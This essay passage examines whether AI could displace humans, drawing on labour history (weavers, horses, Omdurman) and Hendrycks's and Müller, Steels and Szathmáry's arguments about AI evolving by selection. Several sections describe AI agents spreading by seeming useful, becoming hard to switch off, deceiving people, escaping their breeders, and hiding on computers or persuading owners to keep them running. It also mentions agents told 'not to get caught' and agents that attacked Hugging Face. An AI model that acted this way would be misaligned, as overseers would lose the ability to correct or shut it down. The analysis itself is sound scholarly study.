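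The best objection comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues. They argue that it is a mistake to see systems such as language models mainly as intelligent agents. A language model reorganizes what huge numbers of people have written so that others can use it, so it belongs in the same family as writing, print and libraries. On this view, a model that produces a new paragraph gives its user a new kind of access to human culture. The Myanmar case seems to support them, since Facebook's managers had chosen to reward posts that kept users engaged, and calling the algorithm an agent risks excusing the managers for that choice.

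The objection is strong on where a model's knowledge comes from and who is to blame. It is weaker on who decides, because a system can draw everything it knows from people and still make choices that no person made or foresaw. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had learned from human writing, but nobody had told them to attack anyone. Facebook's algorithm is a less extreme case, since people set the goal and the software made the individual choices. Nobody at Facebook had read most of the posts its algorithm was promoting, whereas a printer in Speyer could have read Kramer's manuscript and turned it down.

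## Machines and weapons: the workers, horses and peoples who were displaced

Printing ruined the trade of copying books, but few people had ever practised it. Weaving employed far more. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, Britain had too few weavers to use it all, and their pay rose. The power loom later replaced most of them. By the usual estimates, the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 in 1850.

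Some textile workers fought the owners of machines that could do their work. Between 1811 and 1816 these workers, known as Luddites, broke into workshops, mostly at night, and smashed the machines they blamed for low pay. Hardly any of them could vote. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January.

### Wages and output in industrial Britain

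The economic historian Allen (2009) argued in *Engels' pause* that most workers gained very little for about two generations, so the weavers' losses were not matched by large gains for most other workers. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who published a famous account of English workers' poverty in 1845, just as the period was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

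When wages grow more slowly than output per worker, workers' share of national income usually falls. Allen estimated that it fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to owners of capital rose from 20% to over 40%. By about 1900 the workers' share had returned to its late eighteenth-century level.

He thinks the same process caused the pause and ended it. The new machinery raised the return on capital from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners saved much of this profit and bought more machinery with it. Once they had built up enough to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. This recovery depended on owners needing workers to run the machines. Mill owners who bought more looms had to compete for people to mind them.

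Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He puts the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 38–39%, not 46%. More importantly, he objects to Allen's dividing wages by the cost of living. This correctly measures what workers could buy, but labour's share of income depends on wages compared with the price of what workers make.

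Suppose a mill pays a weaver 10 shillings a week and sells his cloth for 20, so he gets half. A better loom then doubles his output, and the price of cloth halves. The mill still takes in 20 shillings and pays him 10, so his share is still half. Although he produces twice as much, his real wage hasn't risen if he spends it on bread and rent that cost the same as before. The buyers of cloth gained, and many of them lived abroad.

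Using the price of output, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits still grew, from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. He also notes that Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, over twice the rate the economy could previously have sustained without wages falling. Going by earlier experience, the extra people should have cut real wages by about a quarter, but wages rose.

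Even the 12% figure is uncertain. Crafts notes that other researchers put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 35% or 46.5%, though he sees no good reason to prefer their data. Wages probably lagged behind output for decades, but it is much less certain that machines moved income from workers to owners. The weavers' losses don't depend on the answer, because average wages can hold steady while a whole trade disappears.

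### A model of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use a model that makes it easier to see when machines harm workers in general. They divide production into tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. In the simplest version, the tasks form a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. Customers spend the same amount on each task, and the line always has a length of 1, so labour's share of income is just the length of the part that people do:

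labour's share = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect. Inventing a new task raises *N*, and the oldest task drops off the bottom of the line because customers no longer want it. If people do the new task, this produces what they call the reinstatement effect. Here is an example:

| | Tasks in use | Machines do | People do | Labour's share |
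|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| After automation | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| After new tasks for people | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |

Now suppose that after the automation in the second row, machines take every new task as soon as somebody invents it. The formula no longer works, because machines are doing tasks at both ends of the line, but labour's share is still the length of the part that people do. When *N* reaches 1.1, people still do the tasks from 0.5 to 1, so their share is still 0.5. It stays at 0.5 until *N* reaches 1.5, because the tasks dropping off the bottom are old machine tasks. After that, the tasks dropping off are ones that people do, and labour's share falls to 0.2 when *N* reaches 1.8 and to zero when it reaches 2.

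In this version, machines take over no more human tasks after the initial automation. Instead, customers gradually stop wanting the things people still do. Workers could therefore lose their place even if AI never learned to do most of today's jobs, so asking whether AI can do those jobs isn't enough.

A smaller labour share doesn't always mean lower pay, because total wages equal that share multiplied by output. If the share falls from 0.6 to 0.5, workers as a group break even when output grows by 20%, and they gain if it grows by more. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this gain from higher output the productivity effect. But the growth needed to break even rises quickly as the share falls. At 0.1, output would have to be six times its starting level, and at zero no amount of growth would help.

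In the United States, the balance has become less favourable to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), they also found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

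Economists now use the same framework to model AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40% if AI leads to no new work for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labour's share holds steady only if new tasks absorb people faster than AI displaces them. The paper lists overseeing AI, writing prompts and checking AI's output as examples of new tasks. However, an AI system might also learn to check another system's output. These models can show what would follow from a given rate of new work, but not what that rate will be.

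### Jobs that are new since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people have kept finding new tasks. The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its staff match the answers to an index of about 35,000 job titles. They can add a title when they repeatedly come across a job that fits none of the existing ones. *New Frontiers* compares successive editions of the index, excluding titles that were only new names for old jobs, and estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The proportion was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

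This doesn't show that most people do work that didn't exist in 1940, though people often read it that way, and Brynjolfsson describes an earlier version of the finding in nearly those words. The Bureau added "sommelier" only in 2010, long after restaurants began employing people to choose wine. Many other new titles are for specialized versions of older jobs, such as an electrician who installs solar panels.

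The 60% is also an indirect estimate, because the Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title. If 40% of the titles in an occupation were new, the researchers assumed that 40% of its workers held them. They could test this assumption with the 1940 census, which preserves people's own descriptions of their jobs. Occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than the number of titles. The method may therefore exaggerate the amount of new work in fields where titles multiplied.

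Autor and colleagues also used the text of US patents to distinguish augmentation from automation. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled descriptions of what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled descriptions of the tasks its workers do. For example, a method for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians, and a coat that needs no ironing as automation for laundry workers. Many occupations experienced a lot of both. Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment, while automation reduced employment and led to no new titles. The results held when the researchers used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to separate the effect of technology from other causes.

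New work came largely from growing demand and from inventions that made workers' products better or more varied, rather than appearing automatically to replace what machines took. Much of it went to people other than those who had been displaced. Before 1980, many new jobs were middle-paid ones in factories and offices. Since then, most have been highly paid professional jobs or, to a lesser extent, low-paid service jobs. Workers without a degree who would once have moved into a new kind of office job have more often ended up in personal care. Autor and colleagues think automation has also become more damaging to employment since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful, though they warn that their measures are too crude for them to be sure.

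*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) covers Britain and the United States since 1620. It reports that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 and again after 1970, even though output per worker grew in both periods.

The speed of change also matters. Weber argues that new jobs replace old ones smoothly only when change is slow enough for young people to train for them. A weaver's daughter could become a typist, but the weaver probably couldn't. Sixty years of slow wage growth was longer than a weaver's working life.

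### What AI has done to jobs so far

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to displace workers concerns the young. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, which handles payrolls for millions of Americans. Between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, which fits the patent evidence.

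Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The Stanford team tried to rule out this explanation by comparing exposed and less exposed workers at the same firm and repeating the analysis without technology companies. The gap remained, but the result isn't conclusive, because a firm that is cutting costs might stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring receptionists, whether or not it uses AI.

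Other researchers have found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely in these occupations by 2024, but their average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1%.

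Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, studied American workers in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). They measured exposure to AI partly by how people use the company's Claude models at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but some tentative evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people into exposed occupations. Anthropic sells AI but has also warned loudly about job losses, so it is hard to say which way its interests would bias the result.

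These findings are compatible. An employer can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. Displacement could therefore continue for some time among people trying to enter an occupation before it showed up in the pay or unemployment of those already in it. For now, the evidence supports some displacement of young workers from particular jobs, but not a general fall in the demand for human work. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these data were collected, so reassuring results about the chatbots of 2024 offer only limited reassurance about later systems.

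### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules in America grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the country. Trains took over long journeys, but they brought so many goods to the stations that people needed more horses to cart them away. In the terms of the task model, horses lost some old tasks and gained new ones. An economist in 1900 would therefore have had good reason to be optimistic about horses' prospects.

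The number of horses and mules on American farms reached about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about a quarter of a million in 1920 to nearly 5 million. Lorries and cars took over most of the horses' work on the roads. Owners sold many of their horses for slaughter and stopped breeding replacements. Growing feed had at one time taken up about a quarter of American cropland, and much of that land went to other uses.

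The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected something similar to happen to people. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important to production, just as horses had become less important on farms until tractors replaced them all. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he had also used horses to criticize labour productivity, a common measure of progress that divides output by the number of workers or hours worked. Suppose a farm with ten horses harvests 100 tonnes of grain, or 10 tonnes per horse. If the farmer buys tractors, gets rid of nine horses and still harvests 100 tonnes, output per horse is ten times as high, even though the remaining horse may do no work. Output per worker can likewise rise without workers becoming more valuable.

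Leontief's prediction looked wrong for at least three decades. In 1982 he worried that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and late that year it was above 10%. But Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that it later fell to 5.5% or less several times. Technology disrupted particular workers and made pay more unequal, but it did not cause unemployment to keep growing.

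Leontief's critics have usually explained this by pointing out that horses, unlike people, couldn't learn new work, owned nothing and couldn't vote. These differences are real, but highly capable AI would affect each of them differently.

So far, people's best protection against displacement has been their ability to learn new work. When machines took over farming and weaving, people learned to type, nurse and write software, which no machine could then do. This protection depends on people learning new tasks sooner or more cheaply than machines do. If AI systems could learn any new job as fast as a person and do it for less, learning new work would no longer get people hired.

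Many economists would object that people will always have a comparative advantage in some work, however good AI gets, but this doesn't determine how much that work will pay. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ one, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Horses had a comparative advantage in something too. But if it costs $100 a year to feed a horse and a tractor can do its ploughing for $60, no farmer will value the horse's work at more than $60, so he can't afford to keep it. Similarly, if an AI system can do a job for $2 an hour, an employer who only wants the job done will not pay a person more than that.

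The more plentiful AI is, the lower this ceiling falls. If chips and electricity are scarce, companies will use AI where it earns the most, its price will rise, and people can earn a decent living from the remaining work. Horses had no such protection, because factories could build as many tractors as farmers wanted. Customers also want a person in some jobs, much as riders still want horses. The United States has nearly 7 million horses today, most of them kept for riding, racing and company. People may go on paying to watch human footballers or talk to a human priest, but it is hard to see how such jobs could employ most of the population.

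Property could remain a source of income however much AI improves. A horse that owned its farm could have profited from the tractor that replaced it. People who own shares in AI companies, or in the land and power stations those companies need, could grow richer as the value of human work fell. But this helps only those who own enough, and most people own little apart from their home and their ability to work.

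The vote could survive too. In principle it makes up for unequal ownership, because a majority can tax the owners of machines and share out the money, which horses could never do. It is less certain that people could keep using the vote this way. British wages began to rise in the 1840s, when few workers could vote, so employers' need for workers must have helped them before the ballot did. People no longer needed as workers would have only their political rights to rely on, and they might lose political influence as their labour lost value.

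### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson calls this danger the Turing Trap because the people who lose out also lose the power to reverse it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could think by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation, and Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have aimed at imitating people ever since. As the imitation improves, employers need workers less, and workers lose the bargaining power that came from being indispensable. Society could in theory tax the owners of the machines to support everyone else, but the recipients would be in no position to object if the owners stopped paying.

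He thinks three groups are pushing society towards it. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people provide a clear target and proof that it can be reached. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a business, and labour is the largest cost at most companies. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. If one company makes a billion dollars with a thousand workers and another makes the same amount with none, the government collects payroll and income taxes on the first company's wages and nothing comparable from the second.

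Brynjolfsson proposes removing these incentives and building AI that helps people do new things. If Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and unlimited clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then came from new goods rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

This is a good argument for inventing new things, but it doesn't show that people would have to make them. Machines that could do every Greek job might also invent antibiotics and run the factories that produced them. In the task model, Brynjolfsson is recommending a higher *N*, which restores labour's share only if people get the new tasks. His argument is stronger for the near future, while AI still does some parts of a job well and others badly. He cites a 2018 study he did with two colleagues,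 which looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Because of its age, the study is only weak evidence of the limits of current systems.

His best historical evidence about redistribution comes from trade. Economists had long recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the workers and regions that lost from it. The winners gained power and mostly didn't pay, even though the losers could vote. That is a bad sign for anyone who expects the owners of AI to share its benefits without being forced to.

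Falling into the trap would not by itself end human dominance, because the owners would still be people and would still decide what machines did. But most people would lose their say in those decisions, a loss many peoples have already suffered.

### Omdurman and the guns of empire

On 2 September 1898, outside the Sudanese city of Omdurman, about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state attacked an army of about 26,000 under the British general Herbert Kitchener. Kitchener's men had magazine rifles, artillery and Maxim guns, which could fire several hundred rounds a minute. Most of the Mahdists advanced across open ground with spears, swords and older rifles. By early afternoon, about 11,000 Mahdists were dead, and Kitchener had lost 48 men. Britain and Egypt then ruled Sudan jointly, with Britain holding most of the power, until Sudan became independent in 1956.

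The Mahdists had won earlier battles. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army with a British commander, and in 1885 they captured Khartoum and killed General Charles Gordon. By 1898 their enemies had changed their transport as well as their guns. Kitchener had built a railway across about 370 km of the Nubian Desert, bypassing the rapids that blocked the Nile. It carried food, ammunition and even gunboats in sections, and brought his machine guns within reach of Omdurman.

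The historian Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that such technologies explain much of the timing of European conquest. Europeans had wanted territory for centuries, but disease, distance and armed resistance made large parts of Africa and Asia too difficult to take. Steamboats carried them up rivers, quinine protected them against malaria, and fast-loading rifles let small forces beat much larger ones. Headrick thought these technologies made conquest practical for governments and adventurers who already wanted it. By his figures, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and more than 84% in 1914.

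Omdurman is one of the clearest historical cases of technology helping to displace a whole people from power over their own country. But the Maxim guns gained nothing from the victory, and humanity lost no control over them. Most of the soldiers on the winning side were Egyptian or Sudanese, so the winners were those who commanded the better-equipped army, not simply Europeans defeating Africans.

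A people could sometimes avoid conquest by getting the same weapons. Two years before Omdurman, an Ethiopian army of about 100,000 defeated about 17,000 Italian and colonial troops at Adwa. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's. Ethiopia stayed independent until Italy invaded again in 1935.

Menelik could use Italian rifles against Italy because a rifle works for whoever holds it. But customers of many AI systems only rent access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer can refuse service to a customer at any time, by choice or on its government's orders. A country could avoid this by running models that anyone can download, but it would need enough chips and might have to settle for weaker models. If AI becomes as important to armies as rifles were in 1896, countries that rent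 it will be much less secure than Menelik was.

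## The view that evolving AI would be a rival to humans

Menelik's army got rifles because he wanted them and could pay for them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that some AI systems may instead come to spread simply because they have traits that help them do so. He thinks many of these traits would be bad for people.

He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Each premise needs its own defence, because things can evolve without becoming rivals to humans, as dairy cows have for thousands of years.

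### Variation, inheritance and competition

The claim that AI systems will evolve is the easier one to defend. These systems already vary, and Hendrycks expects them to keep varying because an army, a bank and a student want different things from them. New systems also inherit a great deal from old ones, because developers reuse data and designs that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems spread more than others because they are cheaper or more accurate.

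Web browsers did all this without causing much concern. Hendrycks worries about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because they could have traits that help them spread without helping their users. If customers can't tell a useful agent from one that only seems useful, both will sell. An agent built into a company's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An owner who wants an agent to earn more has a reason to give it more money and access, so agents that are good at gaining influence tend to get more of it.

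Competition makes it hard for owners to restrain their AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Human oversight comes under the same pressure. If the supervisor of an advertising agent corrects nothing for a year, her salary starts to look like a waste of money, and a company that keeps paying it has higher costs than one that doesn't.

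Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already shows developers giving up safety for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, 20 years later, taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could tell why it chose a move. Large language models picked up abilities that their developers had not planned and discovered only after release. This history is good evidence that developers will sacrifice their understanding of a system to make it perform better, but weaker evidence that they will sacrifice obedience, since a modern chatbot follows instructions in ordinary English and Deep Blue could only play chess.

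### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it tends to spread a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat the ant. Lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Neither animal understands reproduction, but the behaviour spread because flukes and lions that acted this way left more offspring.

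By this standard, he says, an AI that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly. The definition is so broad that selfishness alone is no reason for fear. The power loom also put weavers out of work as it spread, but it did what its owner wanted. A system becomes a rival to people in general only if it can spread against the wishes of the people who own and use it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection alone could give AI agents a harmful trait. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes cost nothing, but an agent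 paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt reworded from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, but this uses more tokens. An agent that used 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in its fifth. Prompts that discouraged writing out the working lasted longer, and by the end some of them described the agent as "a silent calculator".

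Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory or feedback, so none of them could have been scheming. The rewording doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs the increase could be due to chance.

In this case, selection clearly damaged a trait that nobody meant to change. But the market paid in full for wrong answers, which few customers would do if they could check them, and the researchers controlled all the copying. The agents became useless rather than rivals to humans. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science* by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and the silent calculators suggest how that title could be right.

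Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Ants work for their colonies, and vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks replies that selfish newcomers can easily exploit a group of altruists. He adds that selfish people need other people to achieve their goals, while AI systems might eventually need nobody. His argument is therefore much weaker for AI that still relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

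### The Price equation

Hendrycks bases his claim that Darwin's theory applies outside biology on an equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average amount of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

- *z* is how much of the trait a member of the population has, *z̄* is the average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one round.
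- *w* is the number of copies that a member leaves in the next round, and *w̄* is the average number.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of copying and the trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, and it measures selection.
- E(*w* × Δ*z*) is the average difference between members and their copies, with members that leave more copies counting for more. It is zero if the copies have the same amount of the trait as the originals.

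Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of a population of AI systems and leaves 1.1 copies per round, while every other system leaves one. Let *z* be 1 for the variant and 0 for the rest, so that *z̄* is just the variant's share of the population, *p*. If copying is exact, the last term disappears and the equation becomes

Δ*p* = 0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × *p*)

At first the variant gains only about 0.1 percentage points a round, which would be easy to miss. By the time it has half the population, it is gaining 2.4 points a round. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1:99 and grows by 10% each round, so the two are equal when

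1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 rounds

After another 48 rounds, the variant has 99% of the population.

In a species with 25-year generations, 48 rounds of selection take 1,200 years. If companies replace their agents every week, the same number takes 11 months. Hendrycks imagines software that changes itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour, in which case 48 rounds would take less than half an hour. But a change counts as a round of selection only if some variants have had time to spread more than others. If agents spread by winning customers, they can't evolve faster than customers choose between them.

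The last term of the equation matters because it allows for people correcting the effects of selection. Suppose that each round, developers find some of the variant's new copies and retrain them into ordinary systems. If they catch 1 in 11, the variant can't spread, because its advantage is cancelled (1.1 × 10/11 = 1). If they catch 1 in 20, it spreads until it makes up about 45% of the population.

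The Price equation applies to dairy cows, which people breed for their own use, as well as to liver flukes, which are parasites. It supports Hendrycks's claim that AI systems can evolve, but it can't show that they will become selfish, because that depends on which traits go with more copying and on how well people correct the copies.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher developed the argument further in *Evolvable AI*, published in the American journal *PNAS* in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open competition and nobody controls the copying.

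In his critical essay on the paper, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses its examples of each scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to a breeder scenario. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems that people chose. Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, is a small ecosystem sealed inside a computer. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, started it with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself and competed with its own copies for memory and processing time. Parasites that Ray had not planned soon appeared. They had only 45 instructions, having lost the code for copying, and used their neighbours' code instead.

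Müller and colleagues think AI is getting closer to escaping its breeders, though they don't claim it has already done so. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then prefer the versions that keep users hooked, and a criminal may prefer those that get past filters. Boudry objects that all of these people and companies are still breeders.

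People have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, explains why the team thinks this may not hold for AI. Farmers bred cows for milk, and producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which would help a system deceive people and escape. This is the best new argument in the paper, though it shows only that such systems would be better able to escape, not that they would try. Shepherds have bred collies for cleverness and still control them, but shepherds remain far more intelligent than their dogs.

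Breeders also have to judge a complicated system by its behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that this makes rare disasters easy to miss. If a model does something terrible in one task out of 10,000, a company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times.

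### Learned traits and borrowed parts

A copy of an AI agent can keep everything the original learned. Software therefore fits the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's idea that animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Biologists long ago rejected this idea as a general account of evolution. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles he built up at work.

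*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how much this speeds up evolution after a change in the environment. With natural selection alone, a population has to wait for the few members that already suit the new conditions to multiply. The rarer they are, the longer this takes, without limit. A variant with the 10% advantage in the earlier example needs 145 rounds to reach half the population if it starts at one in a million. But if all the members can learn and pass on what they have learned, they can all improve at once, so it no longer matters how rare the best ones were. Adaptation is faster still if each member also tries out several altered versions of itself and keeps the best. In the model, this order from slowest to fastest holds as long as the learning is effective enough.

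Lo and Zhao also find that faster adaptation can make matters worse. Suppose a company scores its customer service agents by how many complaints they close. Agents that try more versions of themselves will discover sooner that they can close complaints without solving anything, and their scores will keep rising as the service gets worse. In the model, members that behave as intended eventually leave the most copies, so natural selection corrects such errors, though it may do so slowly. Hendrycks doubts this because he expects selfish systems to leave the most copies.

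AI systems could also take working parts from one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with antibiotic resistance, which bacteria often get by copying genes from quite different bacteria rather than through their own mutations. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could go further by predicting what it needs to survive and copy itself, then finding code that provides it. A borrowed part must still work in the system that takes it. Programmers can fairly easily combine the weights of two models descended from the same original, but this seldom works with unrelated models. Separate programs are easier to share, and an agent that can write code can adapt them.

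### Comparison with earlier technologies

Evolvable AI would combine abilities that no earlier technology has had together, at least in the ecosystem scenario:

| | Copies itself? | Inherits changes? | Acts on its own? | Needs people to reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Yes | No | Spreads but makes no choices | No |
| Wheat | Yes, by seed | Yes | Grows but makes no choices | Mostly, because ripe ears keep their grain |
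| Printing press | No, it copies texts | Only through designs that people keep | No | Yes |
| Steam engine | No | Only through designs that people keep | Can regulate its speed but makes no choices | Yes |
| Evolvable AI (breeder scenario) | Only when people allow it | Yes, including learned traits | Yes | Yes, people control copying |
| Evolvable AI (ecosystem scenario) | Yes | Yes, including learned traits | Yes | No |

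The combination of abilities in the last row is new for a technology, but rats have nearly the same one. They reproduce without permission, inherit changes (though not learned ones), and go where they like. People have poisoned them for centuries, and some populations have evolved resistance to the poison, but rats have never threatened human dominance. The four abilities in the table are therefore enough to make something a pest, but to be a rival it would also have to beat people at whatever keeps them in charge.

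Müller and colleagues argue that AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The HUN-REN release gives the example of the rabies virus, which has only five genes but can make an infected dog bite other animals and so spread the virus. This is a fair warning that AI could do harm without being superhuman. It is much weaker support for the claim that AI would displace humans, because rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year without taking any decisions away from humanity.

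Their argument about resources is closer to a claim that AI would displace people. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data as resources that both AI systems and people use. Müller and colleagues expect any efficient self-replicating system to divert some of what people need sooner or later. A population of agents that started with a thousandth of the world's computing power and doubled every month would need all of it after ten months. Owners would notice long before then that their computers had slowed down, and they could switch them off or disconnect them. To prevent this, the agents would have to pay for their computers, hide on them or persuade people to leave them running, which would take much more ability than rabies has.

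Hendrycks thinks future AI will have that ability. Computer chips run at least a million times as fast as neurons, and a machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. It could also copy itself with all its skills, while people spend about 20 years raising and educating each new adult. He is right about copying, but the comparison of speeds is much less convincing, because a single thought may take a computer an enormous number of steps, and even a very fast thinker has to wait for experiments and deliveries. The case for rivalry therefore depends on how capable AI becomes as well as on whether it evolves.

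### A new major transition

Szathmáry and another biologist, John Maynard Smith, made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. A major transition changes the units of evolution or how they pass on information. In many transitions, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, for example, and some single cells evolved into animals and plants. Other transitions gave life a new way to store or transmit information, as when DNA took over from RNA.

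Evolvable AI might qualify as an evolutionary transition because it would inherit learned traits and could improve partly by design. Szathmáry warns that in such a transition it would "replace or at least dominate humans". In earlier transitions, the older units usually became parts of the new ones instead of dying out. Mitochondria, for example, lost their independence but remain in nearly every human cell.

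The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested such a transition in *PNAS* in 2025, in which humans and AI would merge into a single evolutionary individual. According to a release on the German science news service idw, whether this happens will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. Humanity might flourish as one half of the pair, or it might end up like mitochondria, extremely numerous but with no control over the whole. Both proposals are speculative, and neither gives a way to tell which outcome is more likely.

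Some people would welcome successors, as Butler half pretended to. Hendrycks quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and finds this acceptable because he sees them as part of a grander development towards complexity. Hendrycks objects that this confuses evolution with progress. Evolution has produced endless arms races that leave neither side better off, and AI systems caught in one might suffer too.

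### Controlling how AI reproduces

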